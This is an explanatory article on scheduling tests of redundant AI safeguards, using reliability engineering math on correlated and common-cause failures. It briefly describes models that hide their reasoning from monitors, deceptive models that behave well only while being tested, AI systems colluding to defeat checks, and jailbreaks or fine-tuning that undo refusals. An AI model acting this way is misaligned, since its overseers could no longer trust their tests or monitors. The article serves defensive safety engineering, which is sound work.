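# Scheduling Safety Tests of Redundant AI Safeguards

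## Redundant safeguards and how all of them can go untested at once

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or helping a person cause it. Developers of the most capable models use several kinds. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate filters over what users type and what the model answers, check accounts for suspicious patterns, and restrict what the model can reach. Engineers call this defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert assessment, gives the usual reason for it, which is that every safeguard has limitations, so preventing some harms may take several. It also notes that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses.

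A safeguard that has stopped working often gives no sign of it. On most days, a filter that someone switched off looks the same as a working filter that has received no dangerous requests. Reliability engineers face the same problem with backup generators, which sit idle until an emergency and can be broken for months before anyone finds out. Developers therefore test their safeguards, but the evidence from each test goes stale. If they test every safeguard against one harm in the same week, the evidence for all of them also goes stale in the same week, and for a while nobody can show that any of them works. Spreading out the tests makes the evidence go stale at different times, without adding any tests.

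### The kinds of safeguard

In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model itself on examples of declining dangerous requests, or use reinforcement learning, in which feedback from people or another AI rewards the responses they want. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, acknowledges in its survey of safeguards that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. Fine-tuning the model again on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo it. Cleverly reworded requests, known as jailbreaks, can get round it without changing the model.

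An input classifier scores the user's request, an output classifier scores the model's answer, and either can block the exchange. Some classifiers are ordinary language models prompted to judge whether a text is harmful, and others are models trained for the job. The kind that needs the least compute is a linear probe, a small classifier that works on the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Probes generally need retraining for each new model version. This matters for scheduling tests because a probe that passed last month may no longer fit the model after a routine upgrade.

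Monitoring of reasoning and actions is used mostly for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools. A monitor, often another model, reads the agent's written reasoning and the commands it issues, and flags or halts whatever looks wrong. A known concern is that a model may start writing innocent-looking reasoning while doing something else.

Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations. Someone who splits a harmful request into harmless-looking steps, or spreads it over several accounts, can evade a classifier that scores one exchange at a time. Much of this monitoring happens after the conversations have taken place. In its September 2026 account of preparing its GPT-6 Astra model for release, OpenAI describes "offline detection and threat disruption" as a layer alongside refusals and classifiers.

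A sandbox restricts what a model can touch by running it in a closed environment with little or no network access and narrow file permissions. Access limits may reserve a risky feature for verified users or require a person's approval before the model runs code. The Frontier Model Forum values both measures because they limit the damage even when the other safeguards have failed.

### When two safeguards are redundant

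Layers of safeguards are redundant in the strict sense when the system fails only if all of them fail. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a lecture on reliability at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of two emergency diesel generators, either of which is enough. Having several layers does not guarantee this kind of redundancy.

The equivalent check for AI is to suppose that one safeguard has failed completely and see whether another, working alone, would still stop a particular harm. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a biological weapon and the refusal training fails, a working output classifier can still block the answer, so the two are redundant for that harm. But the same classifier, built to spot biology text, would not stop an agent from attacking a stranger's server. The relevant safeguards there are the sandbox and,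 if it can halt the agent in time, the action monitor. A developer therefore has to work out redundancy separately for each harm.

Whether one safeguard can back up another depends partly on timing and on how the model is released. Account monitoring that reviews the previous day's logs cannot take back a single dangerous reply, but it might well stop a project that needs weeks of help. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's classifiers, leaving only the protections built into the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined two such protections, data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data, and a training method called circuit-breaking. Adding circuit-breaking to the filtering made the models robust to attacks that put a few worked examples in the prompt.

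Many sensible combinations of layers fail the check. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, treats layers as complements that each deal with a different failure. For example, a guardrail on an agent's actions cannot fully neutralise poisoned data that the agent took in earlier. Losing one such layer leaves its failure uncovered even if the others all work, so a test schedule that counts them as each other's backups will overstate the protection.

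### Working, failed and unverified

At any moment, a safeguard is either working or failed. A failure that nobody knows about is a hidden fault, which shows only when someone tests the safeguard or an attack gets through. A safeguard is unverified when it has no test result recent enough to count. An unverified safeguard may still be working, and most of the time it probably is.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in August 2026 that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside contractors use these platforms to converse with models and rate them. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A flag that Anthropic intended only for internal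 use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the gap later without going back to the raw transcripts.

The consequences seem to have been mild. Anthropic had another model search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from the company's own staff or from deliberate attack exercises. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic's risk rating is more relevant to test schedules. In a February 2026 risk report, published while the fault was still open, the company rated the risk very low. It has since revised that rating to low. The company also wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

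The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes Anthropic's admission that it had misconfigured its training data filters, so that for several model generations they missed transcripts they should have removed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026) describes a configuration error at a testing partner that left models connected to the open internet in an environment that should have been isolated. Both were ordinary mistakes in settings that did not require a clever attacker.

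The contractor case also shows that a recent pass does not guarantee a working safeguard. The classifiers presumably kept running on ordinary customer traffic, so a test on that traffic would have passed whenever it was run during the eleven months.

Even a well-targeted test's result becomes less reliable over time. For equipment with a constant failure rate λ, Golay estimates the chance that a component has failed by time t after its last test as about λt. In his example, λ is one failure per 10,000 hours and the component stands by for 1,000 hours, or roughly six weeks. The chance of a hidden fault rises from zero to about 10 per cent, averaging 5 per cent over that period.

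AI safeguards and the conditions they operate in change quickly. Anthropic warned in its 2025 report on the safeguards for its more dangerous models that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically". The Frontier Model Forum attributes this to attackers developing new ways around safeguards. Developers also replace the safeguards themselves. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for flaws in its biological-weapons classifiers, and the work covered three generations of the classifier in production. If the oldest generation had passed a test in April, that result would have been weak evidence about the newest.

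A schedule needs a validity period, the time for which a passed test counts as evidence that the safeguard still works. For AI, choosing it means judging how fast the model, the safeguard and the attacks are changing. If the validity period ends before the next test, the safeguard is unverified for the days in between. If all the redundant safeguards are unverified on the same days, those days form a shared unverified period.

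### Two meanings of "independent"

People who write about AI testing use "independent" in two ways, and a schedule can go wrong if its author mixes them up.

In one sense, an independent evaluator is one that is free of the developer. The research organisation METR (2026), for example, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that its survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. A developer might not have been so blunt about its own work. Business Standard reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies. Independence from the developer is also a matter of degree, since outsiders often need its help to test well. Anthropic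 gave American and British government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which let them refine their attacks.

The other meaning is statistical. Two safeguards fail independently if one failing does not make the other more likely to fail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for layered safeguards that depends on this condition. If safeguard *i* misses an attack with probability *mᵢ*, and the misses are independent, all the safeguards miss it with probability *m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ*. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand.

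That figure can be far off when the failures share a cause. Suppose a single configuration setting disables all three safeguards, and suppose it is wrong one per cent of the time. Then the three fail together at least one time in a hundred, however good each is on its own. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Anthropic's flag is a small example, because one setting disabled both the blocking and the logging that might have revealed that the blocking was off. Golay notes that his own multiplication for the two generators holds only "ignoring dependencies". *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured jailbreak defences and found that they do not fail independently either.

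Neither kind of independence guarantees the other. An outside evaluator is independent of the developer, but if they try the same set of attacks on three safeguards in one afternoon, a flaw in that set will spoil all three results. A developer's own staff can run three tests that share no method, data or date. It is clearer to call an evaluator who is independent of the developer "outside" and to keep "independent" for failures.

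### The same tests on two calendars

Suppose a system has three redundant safeguards, A, B and C. The developer tests each of them every 90 days, and they always pass. A pass counts for 30 days, including the day of the test. The developer can hold all three tests on day 1 or space them 30 days apart.

| Days | All three tests on day 1 | Tests on day 1 (A), day 31 (B) and day 61 (C) |
|---|---|---|
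| 1–30 | A, B and C current | A current |
| 31–60 | none current | B current |
| 61–90 | none current | C current |

Both patterns repeat from day 91. Testing all three safeguards on the same day keeps them all current for 30 days and leaves none current for the next 60, so the shared unverified period covers two thirds of each cycle. If the tests are 30 days apart, exactly one safeguard is current on any day, so there is no shared unverified period.

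Each calendar has three tests in 90 days and yields 90 safeguard-days of valid evidence (three safeguards for 30 days, or one safeguard for 90). Staggering the tests only redistributes that evidence, and the developer loses the 30 days on which all three safeguards were current. Those days have some value, since a developer might want fresh results on every safeguard for the launch of a new model. A common date also makes it easier to test the assembled system, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that testing in combination can reveal weaknesses among parts that each function correctly alone. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* goes further, holding that a stack has no measured robustness if its members were only ever evaluated separately.

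In return, the developer can discover a shared failure sooner. Suppose a bad configuration change breaks all three safeguards on day 2. With a single test day, the next scheduled test is on day 91. With staggered tests, the next is B's on day 31, so the developer learns of the problem two months sooner if that test can detect this kind of fault.

The benefit of staggering depends on the number of safeguards *n*, the test interval *T* and theeriod *V* for which a pass stays valid. When *V* is shorter than *T*, testing all the safeguards on one day leaves *T* − *V* days in each round when none has a current pass. Spacing the tests evenly, *T*/*n* days apart, leaves no such days if *V* is at least *T*/*n*, and *T* − *nV* days otherwise. With two safeguards instead of three, and the other figures unchanged, a single test day still leaves 60 days without a current pass, while staggering leaves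 30, in two stretches of 15. If a pass were valid for the full 90 days, neither schedule would have a gap.

A developer could also close the gap by testing everything every 30 days, which would triple the number of tests. This is becoming realistic for some tests. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its automated attack system took 24 to 48 hours to match or beat the best human findings on its classifiers, while the paid searches had taken weeks to months. OpenAI is investing in using its own models to continuously test the boundaries of its research environments. Scheduling matters most for slow tests that need skilled people, which are also the tests most likely to run late. The staggered example leaves no room for delay. If B's test slips from day 31 to day 38, no safeguard has a current test for a week.

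## Finding which safeguards are likely to fail together

To start a test schedule, the developer takes each harm and lists every safeguard that could stop it on its own. The developer then compares these safeguards in pairs and notes what each pair shares, because a single fault in something shared could disable both.

### An inventory of safeguards and shared causes

Each pair of safeguards is worth checking for a shared base model, training data, test set, software, staff or release date.

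If the monitor is a prompted copy of the model it watches, it may overlook whatever that model fails to recognise as dangerous. Two classifiers trained on the same examples can have the same gaps even when their base models differ. A shared test set can hide common failures, though it doesn't cause them, because no safeguard is tested against an attack the set leaves out. Shared software includes configuration files and logging, and Anthropic's flag was a shared-software fault. Safeguards released on the same day can also break together. Staff who work on two safeguards can make the same mistake in both because of one misunderstanding. They can also damage both while testing them, which a later section covers.

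Suppose a coding agent might attack a stranger's server, and any one of four safeguards could stop it: refusal training, an action monitor, a filter that blocks commands matching fixed rules, or a sandbox. These safeguards form six pairs.

| Pair | What the two share |
|---|---|
| Refusal training and action monitor | Base model, training data, test set, release date |
| Refusal training and command filter | Test set |
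| Refusal training and sandbox | Nothing found |
| Action monitor and command filter | Test set, software (one gateway runs both) |
| Action monitor and sandbox | Nothing found |
| Command filter and sandbox | Staff, software (one configuration file) |

The first pair looks the worst, but a list of pairs can miss failures that disable more than two safeguards. The gateway links the monitor to the filter, and the configuration file links the filter to the sandbox, so a bad deployment that touched both the gateway and the file would leave only refusal training. It also helps to go through the shared items in the inventory and ask which safeguards would fail if each one did.

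The entries need exact versions. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) requested Claude Opus 5 while testing language models as monitors, but got Claude Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was the model name logged with each call. A developer who chose different models for two monitors to make them less likely to fail together could end up running both on the same model.

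Buying from a second supplier doesn't guarantee that safeguards will fail independently either. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that models from different sources can share training data, design choices or evaluation methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report an odd case in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. If no link between two safeguards is found, the inventory should therefore record only that, and not list them as independent, until someone has measured how often they fail together.

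Engineers quantify shared causes with the beta factor, the fraction of a safeguard's failures whose cause also disables the others. The next section uses it to compare test timings.

### Seven alignment techniques and their shared failure modes

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines which AI safety techniques fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai believed it was the first study dedicated to this question. They compared seven alignment techniques, which are ways to train or design an AI system so that it does not cause harm.

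Developers already use two of the seven, reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback, in refusal training. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor labels the training data for a stronger model. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that are associated with concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces that weaker AIs can do, and developers train those AIs on the combined result.

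Dung and Mai then chose seven failure modes, which are conditions with a non-negligible chance that a technique fails to provide safety:

- Cost: safety takes more money or performance than developers will give up.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in a sudden jump.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate to undermine the check.
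- Emergent misalignment: narrow training, for instance on insecure code, makes a model behave badly across many subjects.
- Evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: a model carries its safety training over to new situations in a dangerous way.

They judged each of the 49 combinations by reasoning from how the technique works and what other researchers had reported. AI feedback, for example, is prone to collusion because the model that gives the ratings could collude with the model that receives them. Human feedback avoids this because people give the ratings. In the table, "yes" means the technique is prone to the failure mode.

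| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
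| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six failure modes, and human feedback has five of them. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to all three being cheap additions to the way developers already train models. Scientist AI shares no definite failure mode with any of the three. Debate and representation engineering overlap only on generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, though they concede that nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice. Generalisation is the most widely shared problem, affecting every technique except Scientist AI.

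A few of these marks are uncertain. In their written discussion, Dung and Mai call iterated amplification prone to deception and collusion, and Scientist AI prone to the capability problem, which contradicts their table. If the table matched the discussion, iterated amplification would have four failure modes instead of two, and Scientist AI would share one failure mode with human feedback. They also count generalisation against representation engineering in one place but not in another.

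Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is one in ten. A small common cause of failure is enough to lose most of the benefit of independence. If one percentage point of each safeguard's 10 per cent comes from a common cause, such as a bad setting, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 per cent, a hundred million times the independent figure.

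The paper is less useful for compiling an actual inventory. Dung and Mai exclude monitoring and other controls on a finished system, so they cover only refusal training among the four safeguards in the coding-agent example. They also mark each failure mode only as yes or no. Two techniques can both be marked as prone to deception even if one fails in 2 per cent of such cases and the other in 60, so counting shared marks does not measure how strongly their failures are correlated. The cost column records a reason for developers not to use a technique at all, which no test of a running safeguard would find. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and their list of failure modes incomplete. An inventory can still use the table's layout, with safeguards down the side and conditions along the top.

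### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Many monitors and classifiers are themselves language models, and here there are measurements. Most of them report a correlation, ρ, between the errors of two models, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that the two always err together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the formula that turns this into a risk. If two safeguards miss a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same inputs, then

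P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When ρ is zero, the chance that both safeguards miss is the product of their individual miss rates. If each misses 10 per cent of cases, both miss 1 per cent when ρ is zero and 5.5 per cent when ρ is 0.5. Even then, the second safeguard stops almost half of what gets past the first. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* notes that a positive correlation shrinks the gain from another layer without removing it.

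The largest comparisons use exam questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice would give 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

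In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with 130 models. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models grade the answers of others, and the graders gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This bias is a problem for anyone who uses one model to monitor another.

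A judge is a model that assesses other models' output, a job somewhat like a monitor's. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 items from each of three datasets about whether one sentence follows from or explains another. Each item had labels from 100 people. On the first dataset, the average error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), converts *n* judges with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges, in this case 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that differences in item difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5 per cent with a finer measure of difficulty.

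The newest models still tend to make errors together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on a general set of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. This is consistent with the formula above, which gives a factor of about 7.4 for an 8 per cent error rate. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. Errors were about as correlated between companies as within one. Frontier judges from different companies averaged 0.42 on the general set, against 0.40 for three Gemini models.

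Mixing strong and weak models did help. The correlation between a frontier judge and a smaller open-weight one was only 0.07. The smaller judges were right just 66 per cent of the time, which is too inaccurate for a main safeguard, but one might be useful as a backup.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. This figure calls for some caution because each error is a forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered 50 per cent would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular blind spot.

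None of these judges was acting as a safeguard. Panels also decide by vote, whereas one block is enough to stop an attack, so "two effective votes" does not mean two effective safeguards. Yang's study is closer to the scheduler's question. He collected 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, including 560 that a safeguard should block, and tested four language-model judges and a list of 174 text patterns on them. One judge missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions and the pattern list missed 13.4 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.4 per cent of these actions, close to the 1.3 per cent (7 of 560) that they did both miss. But two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent both missed 5.2 per cent, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

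Yang calculates the equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. Two fully independent layers score 2. On his stricter count, which does not treat passing an action to a human reviewer as stopping it, any two judges scored between 1.2 and 1.4, and the pattern list with one judge scored between 1.9 and 2.1.

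He also found that a safeguard's own score is a poor guide to its value as a backup. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the pattern list's misses by a fifth but added nothing to a stack of three judges, because the judges already caught everything new that might have mattered.

These results do not show that a pattern list solves the problem. The list missed 53 per cent of one set of actions, which the standard patterns were not written for. On another team's set, its failures were only about halfway to being independent of other safeguards' failures. Yang detected no correlation, but his tests, which could have established independence, did not do so. Nobody was trying to get past the safeguards in these tests.

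Software written by people has the same weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately for one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This happened because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. For the same reason, putting different staff on two safeguards probably helps less than it seems to.

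All of these studies measure what working systems miss, while scheduled tests are mostly meant to find safeguards that have stopped working. If one monitor is misconfigured, that is little evidence that a monitor using another company's model has also failed. But if a new kind of attack gets past one language-model monitor, these correlations suggest that it has a good chance of getting past a second, so the developer should test the second straight away.

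### When the common cause is an adversary

One reader of a news article about Dung and Mai's paper objected to borrowing from nuclear safety at all, because an intelligent adversary, unlike a pump, can look for the moment when a backup is broken. It can also search for a way to cause joint failures that would never happen by chance, and then it hardly matters how correlated the safeguards' failures normally are. The reader thought AI safety could learn from other fields only if they face such an adversary, but allowed that the analysis might be useful for current systems.

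Much of this is right, and security researchers made the point earlier. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* cites 2004 work by Littlewood and Strigini that applies the theory of redundant systems to security by treating the attacker as the common cause of failure. The inventory is still useful on that view because it shows where an attacker could defeat the most safeguards with the least effort. An attacker who finds a weakness in a property that several classifiers share can defeat all of them with the effort needed to defeat one. If the safeguards share nothing, the attacker has to find something that gets past each of them in the same attempt.

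Dung and Mai also considered adversaries. In two of their seven failure modes, deception and collusion, the adversary is the AI system itself. A scheduler can account for adversaries by adding a column for each likely one and identifying which safeguards it could defeat with a single action.

Regular tests can find faults that arise without an attacker, like Anthropic's flag. An adversary benefits from every day these faults go undetected.

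The reply does not provide a number. Yang warns that a score near 2, measured without an attacker, does not show that the safeguards will withstand an attack aimed at the actions both miss. Measuring with an attacker only partly solves this, because the result depends on the attacker. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that the one safeguard that held up well in its experiments let through 3 per cent of attempts by one simulated attacker and 19 per cent by another with a far smaller budget. A beta factor estimated from ordinary faults will therefore probably be too low for deliberate attacks, and nobody can say by how much.

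A deceptive model that can tell when it is being tested, and behaves well until the test is over, will pass no matter when the test is scheduled. This undermines tests of refusal training, and perhaps of a monitor that runs on the same model. Sandbox tests are less affected, because a tester can try to break out of the sandbox without the model's cooperation.

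## Comparing simultaneous, sequential and staggered tests

Engineers worked out decades ago how much the timing of tests changes the chance that all of a system's redundant standby equipment is broken at once. The assumptions in their calculation fit AI safeguards less well than they fit pumps and valves.

### Three ways to arrange the same tests

Contini, Copelli and colleagues (2013) describe three test patterns in *IEC 61508*, a paper named after an international standard for electronic safety systems. In all three, every component has the same test interval, θ (*T* in the earlier formula).

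In simultaneous testing, the operator takes every component out of service and tests them together, so nothing protects the plant during the test. In sequential testing, the operator tests the components one straight after another and never has more than one out of service. In staggered testing, the operator spaces the tests of *k* components θ/*k* apart, where θ is the interval between tests of the same component. With three components and θ = 3,000 hours, the tests fall at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 hours, and the operator tests the first component again at 4,000.

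Simultaneous and sequential testing differ only while the tests are running, but the difference can matter. If both safeguards are out of service together for one day every six months, the system has no protection for about 0.55 per cent of the time, which is more than hidden faults contribute in the worked example below. Contini and colleagues left simultaneous testing out of their calculations because sequential testing is always better. For AI, the difference may disappear, because a developer can sometimes test a copy of a classifier while the original keeps running, or suspend the model until the tests are over. The formulas below ignore the time tests take, so they give the same result for both patterns. From here on, "same-day testing" means either one.

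Sources use different names for these test patterns. In *Unavailability Modeling and Analysis of Redundant Safety Systems* (1979), a report for Argonne National Laboratory on standby equipment in nuclear plants, Vaurio and Sciaudone use "simultaneous" for tests done one after another, because people avoid taking two components out of service at once. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), guidance for people who apply the 61508 standard, uses "synchronised". Contini and colleagues were surprised that the standard does not discuss test patterns, and inferred from its equations that it assumes same-day tests.

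### Two safeguards with unrelated faults

The usual model rests on five assumptions:

- Hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ, so a working safeguard is as likely to break this week as in any other.
- The product λθ is small. Contini and colleagues require it to be below 0.1.
- Each test finds every fault and causes none.
- Repair is immediate and leaves the safeguard as good as new.
- A fault in one safeguard has nothing to do with a fault in the other. (The beta factor relaxes this later.)

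Golay estimated the chance that a single safeguard has a hidden fault at time *t* after its last test as λ*t*, which approximates 1 − e^(−λ*t*) when λ*t* is small. This chance rises linearly from zero just after a test to λθ just before the next test, so it averages λθ/2.

Now add another safeguard and test both on the same day. Both lines start from zero together, so the chance that both safeguards are down is λ*t* × λ*t*. The average over one interval is

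(1/θ) ∫₀^θ (λ*t*)² d*t* = (λθ)²/3.

The peak comes just before the next test and is (λθ)².

With staggered tests, the two safeguards are always half an interval apart. If the more recent test was *t* ago, the other was *t* + θ/2 ago, and the chance that both safeguards are down is λ*t* × λ(*t* + θ/2). The safeguards swap places every θ/2, so it is enough to average over half an interval:

(2/θ) ∫₀^(θ/2) λ*t* × λ(*t* + θ/2) d*t* = 2(λθ)² × (1/24 + 1/16) = 5(λθ)²/24.

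This is 37.5 per cent lower than the same-day figure. The peak also halves, to λθ × λθ/2, because at the worst moment one safeguard has gone θ without a test but the other only θ/2.

The peak probability of failure matters because IEC 61508 grades a safety system by the mean. Contini and colleagues point out that a system whose mean falls in one grade can still spend the last part of every interval between tests in a worse one.

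Multiplying the two averages instead of integrating gives (λθ)²/4, which is a quarter too low for same-day tests and a fifth too high for staggered tests. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains the error for same-day tests. If one safeguard turns out to be down, the last test day was probably some time ago, so the other safeguard is more likely to be down too. The shared test schedule alone makes the two statistically dependent, even if they share no parts, data or staff. Multiplying the averages is correct only if the test dates fall at random relative to each other, a scheme that Vaurio and Sciaudone's Argonne National Laboratory report also covers.

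Tests often run late, so a scheduler needs to know what an uneven gap costs. According to the same course notes, if the two test dates are *a* apart, the mean is

(λθ)²/3 × (1 − 3*a*/(2θ) + 3*a*²/(2θ²)).

For a six-month interval, a three-month gap gives the full reduction of 37.5 per cent, a two-month gap gives 33 per cent, and a one-month gap gives 21 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore remains if a test is a few weeks late, whereas the earlier validity-period calendar allowed no delay.

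Two safeguards of different kinds will rarely fail at the same rate. When the rates differ, λ₁λ₂ replaces λ². Lundteigen and Rausand show this for same-day tests in their lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. The same substitution works for staggered tests, so the ratio of five eighths does not change.

### More than two safeguards

If any one of *k* safeguards is enough, the same-day mean is (λθ)^*k*/(*k* + 1). Contini and colleagues give an approximate formula for the ratio of the staggered mean to the same-day mean, *k*!(*k* + 3)/(4*k*^*k*). The corresponding ratio for the peaks is *k*!/*k*^*k*.

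| Safeguards | Same-day mean | Staggered mean as a fraction of it | Staggered peak as a fraction of same-day peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (λθ)²/3 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| 3 | (λθ)³/4 | 0.333 | 0.22 |
| 4 | (λθ)⁴/5 | 0.164 | 0.09 |
| 5 | (λθ)⁵/6 | 0.077 | 0.04 |

The fractions for the mean agree with other derivations. The 61508 Association published coefficients that match all four fractions to within about 1 per cent, and the Argonne report gave equivalent coefficients for two, three and four components in 1979.

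The lower rows show large relative reductions in values that are already very small. With λθ at 0.06, the same-day mean for four safeguards is below 0.0003 per cent, and cutting that by five sixths makes little practical difference if a single bad setting can disable all four.

Staggering also helps less when one working safeguard is not enough. Suppose three monitors decide by majority, so any two failures disable the panel. The 61508 Association gives a mean of (λθ)² for this arrangement with same-day tests, and two thirds of that with staggered tests.

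### Faults with a shared cause

The beta factor, β, splits each safeguard's fault rate into two parts. Faults whose cause also disables the other safeguard arise at a rate of βλ, and the safeguard's own faults arise at a rate of (1 − β)λ. Engineers treat the shared faults as one imaginary extra component that brings down the whole system when it fails. For two safeguards with same-day tests, *Calculation of system reliability metrics* adds the two contributions:

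βλθ/2 + [(1 − β)λθ]²/3.

The shared-cause term contains λθ, and the other term contains its square. When λθ is small, its square is far smaller, so shared causes dominate even at a modest β. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example in which two of three components must work, tests are yearly and β is 10 per cent. In this example, shared causes account for about 87 per cent of the total.

Staggering shortens these outages too. A shared fault breaks both safeguards, so the next test of either one will reveal it. With same-day tests, a fault that arises at a random moment goes undetected for θ/2 on average. With staggered tests, the developer tests one of the two safeguards every θ/2, so the average is θ/4. The shared-cause term therefore falls from βλθ/2 to βλθ/4, or to βλθ/(2*k*) with *k* safeguards.

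Repairing the safeguard that failed its test ends the joint outage. The other safeguard stays broken until its own test, which could be three months away, unless the developer checks it at once. Krcal and Bäckström (2014), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*, include this check in their definition of staggered testing. When one component fails, the operator also tests every other component that could have failed from the same cause.

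A developer with four safeguards can stagger their tests without giving each one its own date. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2023), in *A Reflection on Time and Parameters in Common Mode/Cause Failures*, propose dividing the shared-cause term by the number of evenly spaced test dates. Testing the safeguards in two pairs, half an interval apart, would halve the term.

Contini and colleagues calculated the combined effect of independent and shared faults. Each component averaged five faults per million hours and was tested every 4,380 hours, or six months. The table gives the mean chance that all the components are down.

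| Beta factor | Two, sequential | Two, staggered | Three, sequential | Three, staggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.027% | 0.015% | 0.011% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 0.069% | 0.036% | 0.055% | 0.018% |
| 10% | 0.123% | 0.064% | 0.109% | 0.037% |

For two components, staggering cuts the mean by 44 per cent at a beta factor of 1 per cent and by 49 per cent at a beta factor of 20 per cent, where the mean falls from 0.229 to 0.116 per cent. The cut approaches one half because staggering halves the shared-cause term, which makes up more of the mean as the beta factor rises. For three components, the cut is about two thirds across this range, because the independent-failure and shared-cause terms both fall by that much.

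At a beta factor of 10 per cent, staggering the tests of the original two components lowers the mean from 0.123 to 0.064 per cent, while adding a third component and testing all three on the same day lowers it only to 0.109 per cent. At a beta factor of 1 per cent, adding the third component is the better choice, because independent faults still make up more of the total. These figures come from a fault-tree program, so they can be used to check the arithmetic but not to estimate how often real components fail together.

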